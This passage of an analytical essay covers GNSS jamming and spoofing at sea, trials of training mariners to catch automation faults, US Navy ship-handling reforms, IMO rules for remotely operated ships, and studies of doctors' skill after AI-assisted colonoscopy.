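Interference affects more than the position on the chart. Among RIN's respondents, 75% reported effects on AIS, 70% on ECDIS, 51% on radar and 29% on radios. Radar can measure the distance to a headland without satellites, but a modern set also displays chart data and AIS targets, and it may take the ship's speed from GNSS. An officer who knows the equipment can switch these off. Britannia P&I's *Navigational Risks at Sea Jamming and Spoofing* (2024), an insurer's advice, tells officers near land to make sure the radar uses speed from the ship's log and to turn off the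 AIS overlay on ECDIS if other ships' data looks wrong.

The gyrocompass has a less obvious connection. On a ship heading north or south it settles slightly off true north, by an angle in radians of roughly

ship's speed in knots ÷ (900 × cosine of latitude).

At 15 knots near the Strait of Hormuz, at 26° north, this error is about 1.1°. The compass can remove it if it receives the ship's speed and latitude, which often come from GPS. Without them, the heading is about a degree off, but an officer can correct it by entering the figures by hand. A false speed could do more harm. If the compass accepted the 100 knots reported off Long Beach, it would apply a correction of about 7° and leave the heading 6° wrong.

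Some small vessels get their heading entirely from satellites. In a gCaptain forum discussion of RIN's report, *The Impacts of GNSS Interference on Maritime Safety*, one mariner describes losing heading in a narrow, winding passage in a snowstorm, with every alarm sounding, the autopilot stopping and the radar picture starting to rotate.

| What fails | What a skilled crew can do | What the crew cannot restore |
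|---|---|---|
| Position on ECDIS | Plot radar ranges or bearings; compare depths | A fix, if there is nothing to observe |
| Radar | Remove the overlays; use speed from an independent log | A steady picture, if the heading has failed too |
| Gyrocompass correction | Enter speed and latitude by hand; compare with the magnetic compass | Little, if someone notices the error |
| Other ships' AIS positions | Track the ships by radar and by eye | The positions that those ships broadcast |
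| Distress equipment | Give the position by voice | The position that an emergency beacon sends |
| Clocks | Use a watch | The time inside equipment that accepts it only from GNSS |

The fourth row is the main worry in crowded waters. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz*, Humphreys suggests that an experienced crew on a single ship might get through by sight, but when many ships broadcast false positions, the electronic chart becomes "just chaos". The fifth row is worse in an emergency, because a crew that knows exactly where it is may abandon ship with a beacon that directs rescuers somewhere else.

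### Practice or redesign

The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency issued Guidance Note 719 on 1 October 2026, urging the industry to review its contingency plans and maintain "resilient navigation practices". Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reports that the agency gave this advice because it considers many alternatives to GNSS unlikely to be available at scale soon. JMIC, a naval information centre, advises ships in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz to consider checking their position near the coast by non-electronic means. According to Harding, international shipping companies are now retraining crews in traditional techniques.

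A sensible company would drill even competent officers before sending them through jammed waters, so retraining does not show that the crews had lost those techniques. The foreword to INTERTANKO's guide claims that overreliance on satellites has eroded officers' competence, but gives no measurements to support this.

Ivana-Maria Carrioni-Burnett, the sea captain who chairs RIN's maritime group, argues that interference "cannot be overcome by traditional navigation techniques" when GNSS receivers are "baked in" to a ship's critical systems. RIN's recommendations therefore concern equipment and information: safety devices that withstand spoofing, better receivers, fewer needless connections to GNSS, official warnings and a live map of interference.

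Carrioni-Burnett's claim is too strong if "overcome" means finding the ship's position, because a practised officer can do that near a coast with a working radar or a clear view. The claim is right about beacons, other ships' broadcasts and the number of people on the bridge, because an officer can't improve any of these by practising fixes. The two sides are mostly addressing different parts of the problem. In the open letter *The growing risks to maritime safety* (2026), 14 northern European states ask for both trained crews and land-based radio navigation.

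There is a deeper reason for wanting both. Skill works on information, and an officer needs an independent source to expose a false position. The standard comparison with dead reckoning fails if the speed log takes its speed from GNSS. Roughly,

chance of catching a false position = *a* × *u*,

where *a* is the chance that an independent source is available and *u* is the chance that the officer then uses it correctly in time. Suppose that *a* is 60% and *u* is 50%, so that officers catch 30% of false positions. Perfect training would raise this to 60%, and perfect equipment to 50%. Raising *a* to 80% and *u* to 75% would also give 60%, without perfection in either. (The percentages are invented.)

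Britain is paying for one new independent source of position, eLoran, a modern form of the land-based Loran system. According to IFSMA, the current plan is for full service in the English Channel by 2030 and in the North Sea from 2032. eLoran will help only if officers or their equipment compare its positions with those from GNSS. Nobody on the Royal Majesty made that comparison effectively with Loran-C.

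Raymaker and colleagues calculate that a transmitter on the ground can reach a ship's antenna at distances of about 26 to 64 km, depending on the height of each. A ship within that range is often close enough to land to measure its distance from the coast by radar, though radar may miss a low coast and cannot detect a submerged shoal. For this kind of interference, officers would do better to practise radar fixes than sextant sights. Airborne transmitters reach further, and Haley and Goward mention recent reports of interference from space. If interference spreads to the open ocean, sextant sights will become important again.

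## Trials of training and practice

Shipping companies are retraining crews to navigate without satellites, and the US Navy has set out to triple the hours its new officers spend learning to drive a ship. Hardly anyone has measured the results. A course can improve one part of competence without improving the others.

### A five-minute video and a drifting compass

The best trial of training for fault recognition is a follow-up to Chan's experiment with the drifting gyrocompass. In *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), Chan and three colleagues showed 60 men a five-minute video and then gave each a 30-minute watch in a simulator. Half were qualified officers, ten of them senior, and half were cadets with at least a year at sea.

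Fifteen officers and 15 cadets watched each of the two videos. One video, on human factors, explained situational awareness, complacency and automation bias (the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence). The other, on equipment, described the autopilot, ECDIS and radar and how autonomous ships might use them.

The ship headed due west on autopilot while the participant did paperwork. Alarms sounded every five minutes to imitate a working bridge. After 12½ minutes the gyrocompass began to drift by 1° a minute. As in the earlier experiment, the autopilot followed it while the radar showed no change of heading, and a second gyrocompass worked correctly. An off-track alarm sounded 12½ minutes after the drift began. The exercise ended five minutes later, when the ship was heading about 253° if the participant had not corrected its course.

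| Step | Human-factors video (30 people) | Equipment video (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the fault and called the captain | 15 | 3 |
| Switched the autopilot to the working gyrocompass | 5 | 3 |
| Also asked for a test of the steering gear, completing the diagnosis | 2 | 1 |

Of the people who saw the human-factors video, 50% noticed the fault, against 10% of those who saw the equipment video. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of

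√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 30) ≈ 10.6 points.

The 95% confidence interval is therefore 40 ± 1.96 × 10.6, or roughly 19 to 61 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the true gap could be anywhere from useful to very large.

The count also depends slightly on the definition of noticing. Twenty-one people recorded a malfunction in the logbook, three more than the 18 who called the captain. Counting those three as having noticed would shrink the gap to 30 points if all of them had seen the equipment video, or widen it to 50 if all had seen the other video.

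### What the video may have done

Chan and colleagues had no group that saw neither video, so the trial cannot show how much the human-factors video helped. The equipment video may have made viewers less likely to notice the compass fault, for instance by making the autopilot seem more trustworthy. In Chan's earlier experiment, without either video, 30% noticed the fault, which is halfway between the rates for the two groups in this trial. That would fit a gain of 20 percentage points from the human-factors video and a loss of 20 from the equipment video. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the compass in the earlier experiment drifted three times as fast and some of those cadets had never been to sea.

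A bigger problem is that participants went straight from the video to the simulator. Having just heard about the dangers of complacency, they could have guessed why they were being put in front of an autopilot. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that officers at sea would start a watch long after any course, and suggest testing people again after an hour, a day or a week.

Every exercise also contained a fault. The human-factors video may have made people better at telling a fault from normal running, or only more suspicious. Being suspicious takes little effort in a half-hour exercise, but over a year of watches it takes up time and attention, and officers whose suspicions are nearly always wrong may start to ignore them, as they do with false alarms. Running some exercises with no fault, and counting how often people reported one anyway, would distinguish the two effects.

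The human-factors video helped much less with diagnosis. Five people who saw it switched to the working gyrocompass, compared with three who saw the equipment video, a difference that could easily be chance. All three people who noticed the fault after the equipment video switched compasses, but ten of the 15 who noticed it after the human-factors video did not. Perhaps the human-factors video alerted people who did not know what to do next. Or perhaps only very capable people noticed the fault after the equipment video, and they would have fixed it anyway. The paper claims that behavioural training also improved diagnosis, but its evidence is a comparison of two people with one.

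The definition of a full diagnosis is rather strict, because even someone who has already found the bad compass must test the steering gear. Only eight of the 60 switched compasses, the step that puts the ship back on course.

Rank also mattered, with 13 of 30 officers noticing the fault compared with five of 30 cadets. After the human-factors video, ten of 15 officers and five of 15 cadets noticed it, compared with three of 15 officers and no cadets after the equipment video. (These counts are inferred from the paper's percentages, which only add up if two of them are swapped.) Chan and colleagues conclude that training had more influence than rank, partly because cadets who saw the human-factors video did no worse than officers who saw the equipment video. But only five cadets and three officers in those groups of 15 noticed the fault, which is too few to show whether training or rank had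 more influence.

A follow-up would need to be larger. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 50% from an untrained rate of 30%, a researcher needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 90 people

in each group. Testing one video against no video, with half of each group waiting a month before the exercise, would take about 360 people if the researcher wanted a reliable answer at both times.

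### Courses in bridge teamwork

The human-factors video condensed ideas that officers already study in a compulsory course. Airlines developed crew resource management after a series of accidents in the 1970s, to teach crews to communicate, share work and challenge one another's mistakes. IMO made the maritime version, bridge resource management, compulsory in 2010. It addresses the kind of failure that occurred on the Royal Majesty, where nobody told the master that the buoy had not appeared.

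In *Can you teach an old seadog new tricks?*, Tvedt, Espevik and colleagues (2018) tested such a course on 94 experienced officers from a Norwegian shipowner. The officers worked mostly in teams of three. They had two days of lectures and two of simulator training, and tests before and after took about another day.

One of the two test exercises involved an injured man on deck. In the other, the GPS position became wrong while the team navigated near a coast, and the officers had to discover the error by looking for other information. Half the teams did the injury exercise before the course and the GPS exercise after it, and the other half did the reverse. Three assessors scored the videos without knowing which exercises came after the training.

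The officers liked the course, scored better on a ten-question knowledge test afterwards, and improved in some attitudes, such as awareness of stress. But the assessors' scores for teamwork, situational awareness and success in the exercise did not change significantly.

With about 25 teams, though, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if it was at least

2.8 ÷ √25 ≈ 0.56

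standard deviations of the teams' changes in score. A smaller benefit could have escaped notice. Tvedt and colleagues add that the shipowner wanted the same course for crews from two very different trades, and that differences in technical skill may have hidden any gain in teamwork. The behaviour scores combined both exercises, so they do not show whether trained teams were better at catching the false GPS position.

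This study also had no untrained group for comparison. That matters more for the knowledge results, because officers answered the same questions twice in a week, than for behaviour, which did not improve. The officers did not discuss the answers between the two tests, but some may have looked out for them.

Teams that worked together well also tended to understand the situation better and to succeed in the exercise. This fits the theory behind the course, but the same assessors scored all three, so a good impression of a team could have raised every score. Tvedt and colleagues knew of no study showing that a maritime course of this kind had changed behaviour. They recommend building the training around the procedures a particular crew uses at work, which seems sensible, but they did not test such a course.

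### The US Navy's ship-handling checks

The largest attempt to improve officers' skills followed two collisions in 2017 that killed 17 American sailors aboard the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain. The US Navy's reviews identified poor training and too little experience at sea among the causes. The reviews produced 111 recommendations, according to *Navy Readiness* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

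Part of the problem began in 2003, when the Navy replaced a six-month course for new officers with software they were supposed to work through aboard their first ship. This saved about $50 million a year. In 2010, GAO found that the Navy had no measure of how the change had affected officers' performance. The Navy returned to classrooms and simulators later that year. The Washington Times (2021) quotes the admiral then in charge of surface forces on the experiment: "It didn't work very well for us."

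Between January and March 2018, the Navy tested 164 officers of the deck, its equivalent of officers of the watch. According to *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Dearth, 2019), the Navy chose them at random from 61 ships and made the test compulsory, so weak or nervous officers could not opt out. Each officer handled a ship in a simulator, took written tests on the collision rules and seamanship, and completed a survey about their experience.

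In a US Navy review of basic seamanship, only 27 of 164 officers passed with no concerns, while 108 had some concerns and 29 (18%) had significant ones. Navy Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship* (2018) reports that many officers were slow to act when a collision was imminent. Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who commanded the surface forces, called the results "sobering". He then told The Washington Times (2018) that the Navy had deliberately tested its least experienced officers and got the results it expected.

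Inexperience explains a lot, but all 164 officers had already qualified to take charge of a warship's bridge. The Navy's training school told GAO that the 29 with significant problems probably should not have qualified, partly because they broke fundamental rules of ship driving.

These officers were on their first tour of duty, so their results provide little evidence about skills that fade over a career. Many had had few chances to learn. Cunha and Dearth describe ships with so many new officers that they competed for time on watch, and officers who joined a ship under repair might not go to sea for a year. In one of GAO's shipboard group discussions, officers reported qualifying without ever standing a watch at sea.

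*Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Salazar, 2020) reports on a random sample of 66 officers tested in 2019, at the end of their first tour. The median officer had 200 hours of experience, while an officer at the 5th percentile had 18 and one at the 95th had 855. Most had not stood a watch in the 90 days before the test. Some skill may have faded in that time, but an officer with 18 hours of experience had very little skill to begin with.

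### Does more time on watch help?

Cunha and Dearth found in the 2018 data that officers with more days on watch, and more special manoeuvres such as anchoring, scored higher in the simulator. Cunha and Salazar found no correlation between experience and proficiency in 2019. The studies conflict less than they seem to, because the 2019 sample of 66 was too small to detect a weak correlation reliably. In a sample that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, and a true correlation of 0.2 would be missed nearly two times in three. The larger 2018 sample therefore deserves more weight.

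Even there, the officers with more experience may have differed in other ways. For example, a captain may assign more watches to a young officer whom he or she sees is capable. Knowledge of the rules was related to proficiency in both years, which may mean that study helps, or that conscientious officers study more and also steer better.

The time since an officer's last course in bridge resource management made no significant difference to the 2018 scores. Cunha and Dearth caution that they had little information on how recently officers had practised, and ask for more detailed data on how skills fade.

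### More hours, and what they achieved

The Navy's main response was more training before and between an officer's first assignments at sea. GAO's figures for required hours of ship-driving instruction are:

| Course | Before the collisions | 2019 | Planned for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic course for new officers | 113 | 126 | 126 |
| Advanced course after a first tour | 61 | 77 | 66 |
| New courses devoted to ship driving | 0 | 158 | 343 |
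| Total | 174 | 361 | 535 |

Most of the increase comes from new courses that combine classroom work and simulators. The Navy planned to spend about $467 million on these courses and two simulator centres by 2025. It also planned to give new officers more time at sea by sending them to ships that would be operational for 15 of the officers' first 18 months. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) found that the other changes to officers' careers were minor and that most officers would prefer to specialise.

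The most promising result came early, in 2018, when the Navy's instructors gave the same simulator test to 18 students who had taken a pilot version of the new ship-driving course. None had served at sea, yet in some cases they outperformed qualified officers with more than a year aboard. This suggests that concentrated simulator practice can teach ship handling faster than an ordinary first tour. But the group was small, "in some cases" is vague, and the students took the test soon after practising in similar simulators, while the qualified officers may not have stood a watch for months.

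In 2019 the Navy tested 38 more officers from the fleet and found no improvement on the year before. Cunha and Salazar found that the scores of their 66 officers had almost the same distribution as in 2018. The Navy's 38 officers had taken their basic course in 2017, before it changed, so their results do not show that the reforms failed. Navy officials said the only difference for these officers was greater awareness of the importance of safe ship driving.

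The 2019 result also shows that two years of attention to the collisions did not noticeably improve performance in the simulator. An officer can know how terrible a collision would be and still turn too late. Chan's human-factors video, which also raised awareness, seems to have helped people notice a fault, but manoeuvring out of a close encounter is a different ability.

### GAO's verdict

GAO concluded in 2019 that the Navy could not tell in the near term whether its investment in training was working. Navy officials said it might take 16 years or more to know whether the training had produced better commanding officers. The Navy had no fleet-wide survey of what officers thought of the new training and planned to stop the independent spot checks after 2021. It also gave captains no standard criteria for qualifying an officer and had no specific plan for using the logbooks in which officers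 now had to record their experience.

GAO's interviews also raised doubts about how well training is retained. In 19 of 24 group discussions, officers said that newcomers found it hard to apply their training aboard, citing long gaps between the course and the job, too much material to remember, and unequal chances to practise. The officers had all trained before most of the changes, so their criticism applies to the old courses, but longer courses would not remove the gap between course and job.

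The Navy has since acted on all four points. In its updates on the recommendations, GAO reports that ten checks across an officer's career were in place by March 2022. They test more than 1,500 officers a year on the work of an officer of the deck. At GAO's suggestion, the Navy gives these tests before any refresher training, so that they measure what officers have retained from earlier courses and time at sea. By early 2024, the Navy had compared the logbooks of more than 1,400 officers with their test scores and used the analysis to help decide how many hours on watch an officer needs to qualify.

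GAO marked its recommendations as implemented, so the Navy now has a way to measure the effect. GAO does not report that proficiency has risen, and it gives no scores after 2018. The Navy should by now be able to compare later scores with those from 2018, because officers who took the first version of the new course were due to finish their first tour in 2022.

The comparison would still be imperfect. The figure of 18% with significant concerns comes from only 164 officers, so its standard error is about 3 points. Even if the later figure were known exactly, the share would have to fall by about 8 points, to around 10%, for the Navy to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Cunha and Dearth also persuaded the school to collect later data in finer categories, which improves the data but makes the old and new scores harder to compare.

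The career checks measure officers' skill and also remove weak officers. In 2018 the Navy limited officers seeking command to three attempts at a ship-handling test, and five of 256 lost their chance of promotion. If captains' scores rise, the Navy will have to work out how much of the increase comes from better training and how much from selecting better officers, because only the gains from training would justify the simulators, even though both would make ships safer.

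Officers themselves are fairly positive about the changes. One told Navy Times' *Surface warfare officers cautiously optimistic about changes since Fitz and McCain disasters* (2022) that "everything that I could've possibly wanted as a junior officer" now existed. Officers can judge well whether they were taught badly before, but are less able to judge how a new ensign would manage in a crowded strait.

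### Dropping and restoring celestial navigation

The ship-handling reforms mostly concern steering and avoiding other ships. The Navy has also changed its mind about an older skill, finding a position by the sun and stars.

*Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), an article by the US Naval Academy's press office, says that the Navy's officer training programme at universities stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2000 and that the Academy dropped it in 2006. The Los Angeles Times (2015) says the Academy stopped in 1998, so the Academy may have cut the subject back before dropping it entirely. The newspaper also reports that all such training in the fleet ended in 2006 and resumed for ships' navigators in 2011. The Navy revived the training because electronic systems are vulnerable and, as an instructor said, "There's no backup."

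The Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in the summer of 2015, but gave it only three hours of a wider navigation course, with slides, homework and tests. Ocean Navigator objected that the syllabus left out the core of the work, taking sights with a sextant. This was a fair criticism of the classroom teaching. Arneson says nearly 600 midshipmen (the Academy's students) also got some practical experience on summer cruises, but nobody reported whether they could find a position by themselves at the end.

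Officers whom the Navy never taught celestial navigation cannot have lost the skill by relying on GPS. A researcher could have compared officers who graduated before, during and after the gap in teaching, and tested each group again a few years later. This would have separated those who had forgotten the method from those who had never known it. No such comparison seems to exist.

The training for navigators, who plan voyages and teach the other officers, has gone further. The Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that the course grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven in 2026. Students take noon sights of the sun with a sextant, visit a planetarium, and combine radar fixes with paper charts. The Navy has ordered all its ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean passages. This practice may matter more than the extra two weeks of training,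 because skills fade quickly without use.

The evidence that the longer course works is weak. An instructor credits it with a 17% increase in graduation and pass rates among enlisted sailors. They may have learned more, but a longer course also gives struggling students more time to pass, even if they remember no more six months later. The entrants or the examinations may also have changed. The course supervisor says that graduates "brag" about navigating 3,000 miles without GPS. At least some crews can evidently do it, but crews that tried and failed would be less likely to mention it.

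The supervisor, Walter O'Donnell, argues that students who learn manual methods first understand what the electronic system is doing and can look at it and think "that doesn't look right". If so, practicing manual navigation would also make them better at spotting faults, and would be worth the time even in waters where GPS never fails.

Chan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They call celestial navigation and paper chartwork outdated parts of the syllabus and want more attention to human factors. Their trial does not settle the argument, because nobody in it received manual training instead. The students aboard Horyzont II are some evidence against O'Donnell's view, since they could navigate by hand but had not noticed the GPS fault themselves. But they were beginners, and a navigator who has taken hundreds of fixes may have a much better sense of where the ship should be.

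The claim would be easy to test. Researchers could give one group of officers a week of manual navigation and another a week on electronic systems. A month later, during an ordinary simulated watch, they could gradually shift the displayed position away from the ship's true position and record which officers noticed.

### Fault drills and practice without GNSS

Chan and colleagues suggest short courses that confront officers with a variety of failures. This is probably the most promising measure that nobody has properly tried. Many officers have never experienced a serious automation fault. A drill could give them that experience and improve their ability to diagnose faults, which the five-minute video did little to improve.

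A test of whether a drill teaches officers to catch faults in general would have to use a fault that was not in the drill. Suppose an officer misses a drifting gyrocompass, learns to compare it with the second one, and catches the same fault the following week. The officer may have learned a general habit of comparing independent sources, or only to check the gyrocompass during drills. Testing the officer with a frozen speed log or a slowly drifting GPS position would show which. Pipchenko and colleagues' exercise suggests that many officers need practice without a satellite position, but success when they repeat the exercise would not by itself show that they could handle a different fault.

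A written procedure is another option, and it is inexpensive. INTERTANKO includes a bridge procedure for jamming and spoofing in its guide for tanker crews. An officer who has never lost GPS can follow its list of checks instead of inventing one under pressure. The procedure helps only after someone suspects a problem, so it should improve diagnosis and taking over more than recognition. Nobody used the emergency card on the Manawanui, which is a reason to rehearse procedures as well as provide them in writing.

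Castro, Conceição and Campaniço Cavaleiro (2022) disrupted the satellite positioning of Portuguese Navy pilotage teams in a simulator to study how the teams' performance related to their experience, training, knowledge and attitudes. The teams that coped best tended to follow a structured response procedure. This is the nearest thing to evidence that such procedures help, but well-drilled teams may be better at following procedures and at everything else. The researchers would have had to give the procedure to only some of the teams to show that it made the difference.

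### Manual fixes on a schedule

A shipping company could follow Bainbridge's advice on regular practice by requiring one fix by hand in every watch near land. If each fix takes three minutes and an officer stands two watches a day for 180 days a year, that comes to

3 × 2 × 180 = 1,080 minutes,

or 18 hours a year. This is less time than a three-day course, and it spreads the practice over months, which should help officers retain the skill. Ships on ocean passages would have to use the sun and stars instead, as the US Navy now requires, and that takes longer.

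No published trial seems to have tested such a schedule on merchant ships. It could fail if officers under pressure to show an inspector a neat log copied the GPS position, as those on the Royal Majesty did, or adjusted a poor fix until it agreed with the display. Recording the distance between the manual fix and the GPS position would make copying easier to spot, because a log full of zeros would be implausible.

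A shipping company could try this fairly cheaply by assigning the schedule to a random half of its ships and leaving the others on their usual routine. After six months, an instructor would ask officers in both groups to take one fix without notice, and would time it. To find out whether the habit also improved fault recognition, the company would need to test the same officers in a simulator that showed a false position without warning.

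### The measures compared

In the table, "untested" means that people recommend the measure but no published trial seems to have compared officers with and without it.

| Measure | Outcome | Strength of evidence | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute human-factors video | Recognition: 50% noticed a compass fault, against 10% after an equipment video. Diagnosis: no clear gain | Moderate for the difference between the videos; weak for the benefit over no video | Unknown; the test followed at once |
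| Course in bridge resource management | Better knowledge and some better attitudes; no measurable change in behaviour | Moderate for knowledge; weak for behaviour, with about 25 teams and no untrained group | Unknown beyond the week of the course |
| Intensive simulator course in ship handling | Manual skill: some students with no sea time beat qualified officers | Weak; 18 students | Unknown |
| The US Navy's reforms as a whole | Manual skill: no published comparison of scores before and after the new courses | None yet, though the Navy collects suitable data | Career checks could show it |
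| Longer course for US Navy navigators | Manual skill: pass rates among enlisted sailors up 17% | Weak; no comparison group or later test | Unknown; practice on ocean passages should help |
| Simulator drills with varied faults | Meant to improve recognition and diagnosis | **Untested** | Unknown |
| Practice without GNSS | Meant to improve manual skill and taking over | **Untested** | Unknown |
| Written procedure for jamming and spoofing | Meant to improve diagnosis and taking over | **Untested**; better teams tended to follow a procedure | Should last if crews rehearse it |
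| One manual fix in every watch | Meant to maintain manual skill and expose false positions | **Untested** | Should last as long as officers do it honestly |

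## What the findings imply for people who oversee AI systems

Regulators are already writing rules for remote operators, who supervise computer-navigated ships from control rooms ashore. Of all the people who oversee AI, remote operators have the job most like that of the officer of the watch. They have to deal with the same faults but have fewer ways of noticing them. Their job depends on training that keeps them ready to take over, and most of the training that might do this remains untested.

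### Rules for ships that navigate themselves

In May 2026 IMO adopted a safety code for cargo ships that a computer navigates or a person controls remotely. It took effect on 1 July, but governments need not apply it. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out a plan to adopt a compulsory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. Governments are meant to gather evidence in the meantime, during an "experience-building phase". The working group ran out of time to design that phase in May, so IMO postponed this work until its December meeting.

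The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* puts a human master in charge of every such ship, aboard or ashore. The people supervising the ship must be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it. The override must be independent of the system it controls. It must also be simple and immediate, and the takeover button on the ferry Aratere was neither.

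Other provisions are hard to meet in practice. Operators must always be "able and prepared to take over", and must have "ample time" to work out what is happening. The code does not specify how much time is ample, although the remote supervisors tested by Veitch and colleagues did worse with 20 seconds than with 60. The code also adopts the bridge standard's principles for alerts, an approach that an IMO sub-committee rejected for engine rooms.

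Remote operators should be qualified to at least the level that STCW requires, with extra training in remote operation and in the particular ship. But IMO wrote STCW for people aboard, and each government may decide whether STCW's training and watchkeeping standards apply ashore. IMO plans to develop guidance during the experience-building phase and binding standards later. The committee also postponed a Saudi proposal to cover how people and automation work together.

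Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency gives more detail in its *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025), a pilot scheme for small unmanned vessels. Operators must hold a seagoing certificate as well as a new one for remote work. To keep the new certificate, they must take a refresher course and log at least 400 hours on duty in five years. An operator could do this by working ten eight-hour shifts a year, without ever having to take over.

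IMO aims to finish revising STCW itself in 2029 or 2030, according to its *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code*, which lists more than 400 gaps in the present rules. One open question, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)*, is how much celestial navigation officers still need.

Another open question is how much sea time a simulator can replace. The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026) reports that a working group provisionally agreed that simulator training could replace up to three months of the sea service required for a first certificate. The group postponed until 2027 any decision on the type of simulator and how many simulator hours would equal a month at sea. *Tales from the international training review* (Robinson, 2026) reports that David Appleton of the union Nautilus thinks delegates should have defined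 good simulator training before agreeing to cut sea time. He has a point, because no published trial shows how many simulator hours are worth a month at sea.

### Judgement without sea time

Mallam has suggested that future operators may never work at sea. The British pilot scheme rules this out for now, but it lets remote work count towards renewing a seagoing certificate, and the international code allows governments to do the same. An operator could therefore qualify at sea and never work there again.

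A remote operator would miss some of the physical signs that an officer aboard can notice. In Chan's simulator experiment, the signs that the gyrocompass was drifting included moving clouds and the clicking of the magnetic compass. A remote operator sees the clouds only through a camera and hears the compass only if someone has installed a microphone. Designers of remote systems therefore have to include independent checks that an officer already has aboard.

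Whether operators also need the judgement that comes from years at sea is much less certain. Veitch and colleagues' small experiment found no advantage for navigators over gamers, while Heffernan and O'Mahony's experienced masters handled crowded traffic better than new officers. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between operators with and without sea time, a researcher would need roughly

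2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 63 people

in each group, all facing the same unannounced faults.

Seafarers also worry about AI that gives advice on the bridge. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed 66 maritime professionals and students pictures of ships at risk of collision, first without and then with an AI assistant's advice. One respondent feared that junior officers would "no longer learn to judge traffic situations". Most respondents said that the assistant had not changed their minds. However, the assistant's advice was always right, so the survey could not show whether they would have rejected bad advice.

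Someone who starts ashore could still learn by supervising crewed ships, working beside an experienced operator and practising many different faults in a simulator. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) drew on 100 studies and found that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Practice should focus on these situations, because quiet monitoring teaches an operator little about either. The first remote operators can teach what they learned on ships, but once they retire, their successors will have only the simulator and one another to learn from, as Bainbridge feared for process plants.

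### Doctors who look for growths with AI

Medicine, unlike shipping, has a record of how well the same experts worked unaided before and after automation arrived. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

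Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The clinics introduced AI in late 2021 and, as part of a trial, switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5).

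The researchers did not assign doctors at random to use AI or go without it, so something else could have caused the fall in adenoma detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists general trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as other possible causes. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, although the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjustment for age and sex. The clinics were also busier, and doctors in a hurry may look less carefully. Eligible examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, even leaving out the first 100 at each clinic after the AI arrived.

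The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more at clinics where they had started higher, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But chance would produce the same pattern, because a clinic that had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, whether or not it starts using AI. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said only that the data "might potentially indicate" deskilling, and that level of caution seems about right.

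If AI did cause the fall, skill decay is an unlikely explanation. After they began using AI, the doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. People with an average of 27.6 years' experience would hardly forget how to recognise an adenoma after three months of such practice. They may instead have kept the skill but got used to waiting for the computer to mark the growth, and so searched less carefully when it was off.

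Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
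|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds, which excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate but not a smaller one.

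The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The Norwegian and Polish results could both be true, because the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas after AI was introduced as before, so the growths they missed may have been mostly small ones, and the Norwegian measure excludes anything under 5 mm. The Norwegian doctors also knew that the AI had been removed permanently, whereas in Poland its availability varied from day to day.

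In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later got better results than those who had trained conventionally. But they studied only six doctors, too few to tell whether the difference came from the training or from the doctors themselves.

### Learning with AI and checking its work

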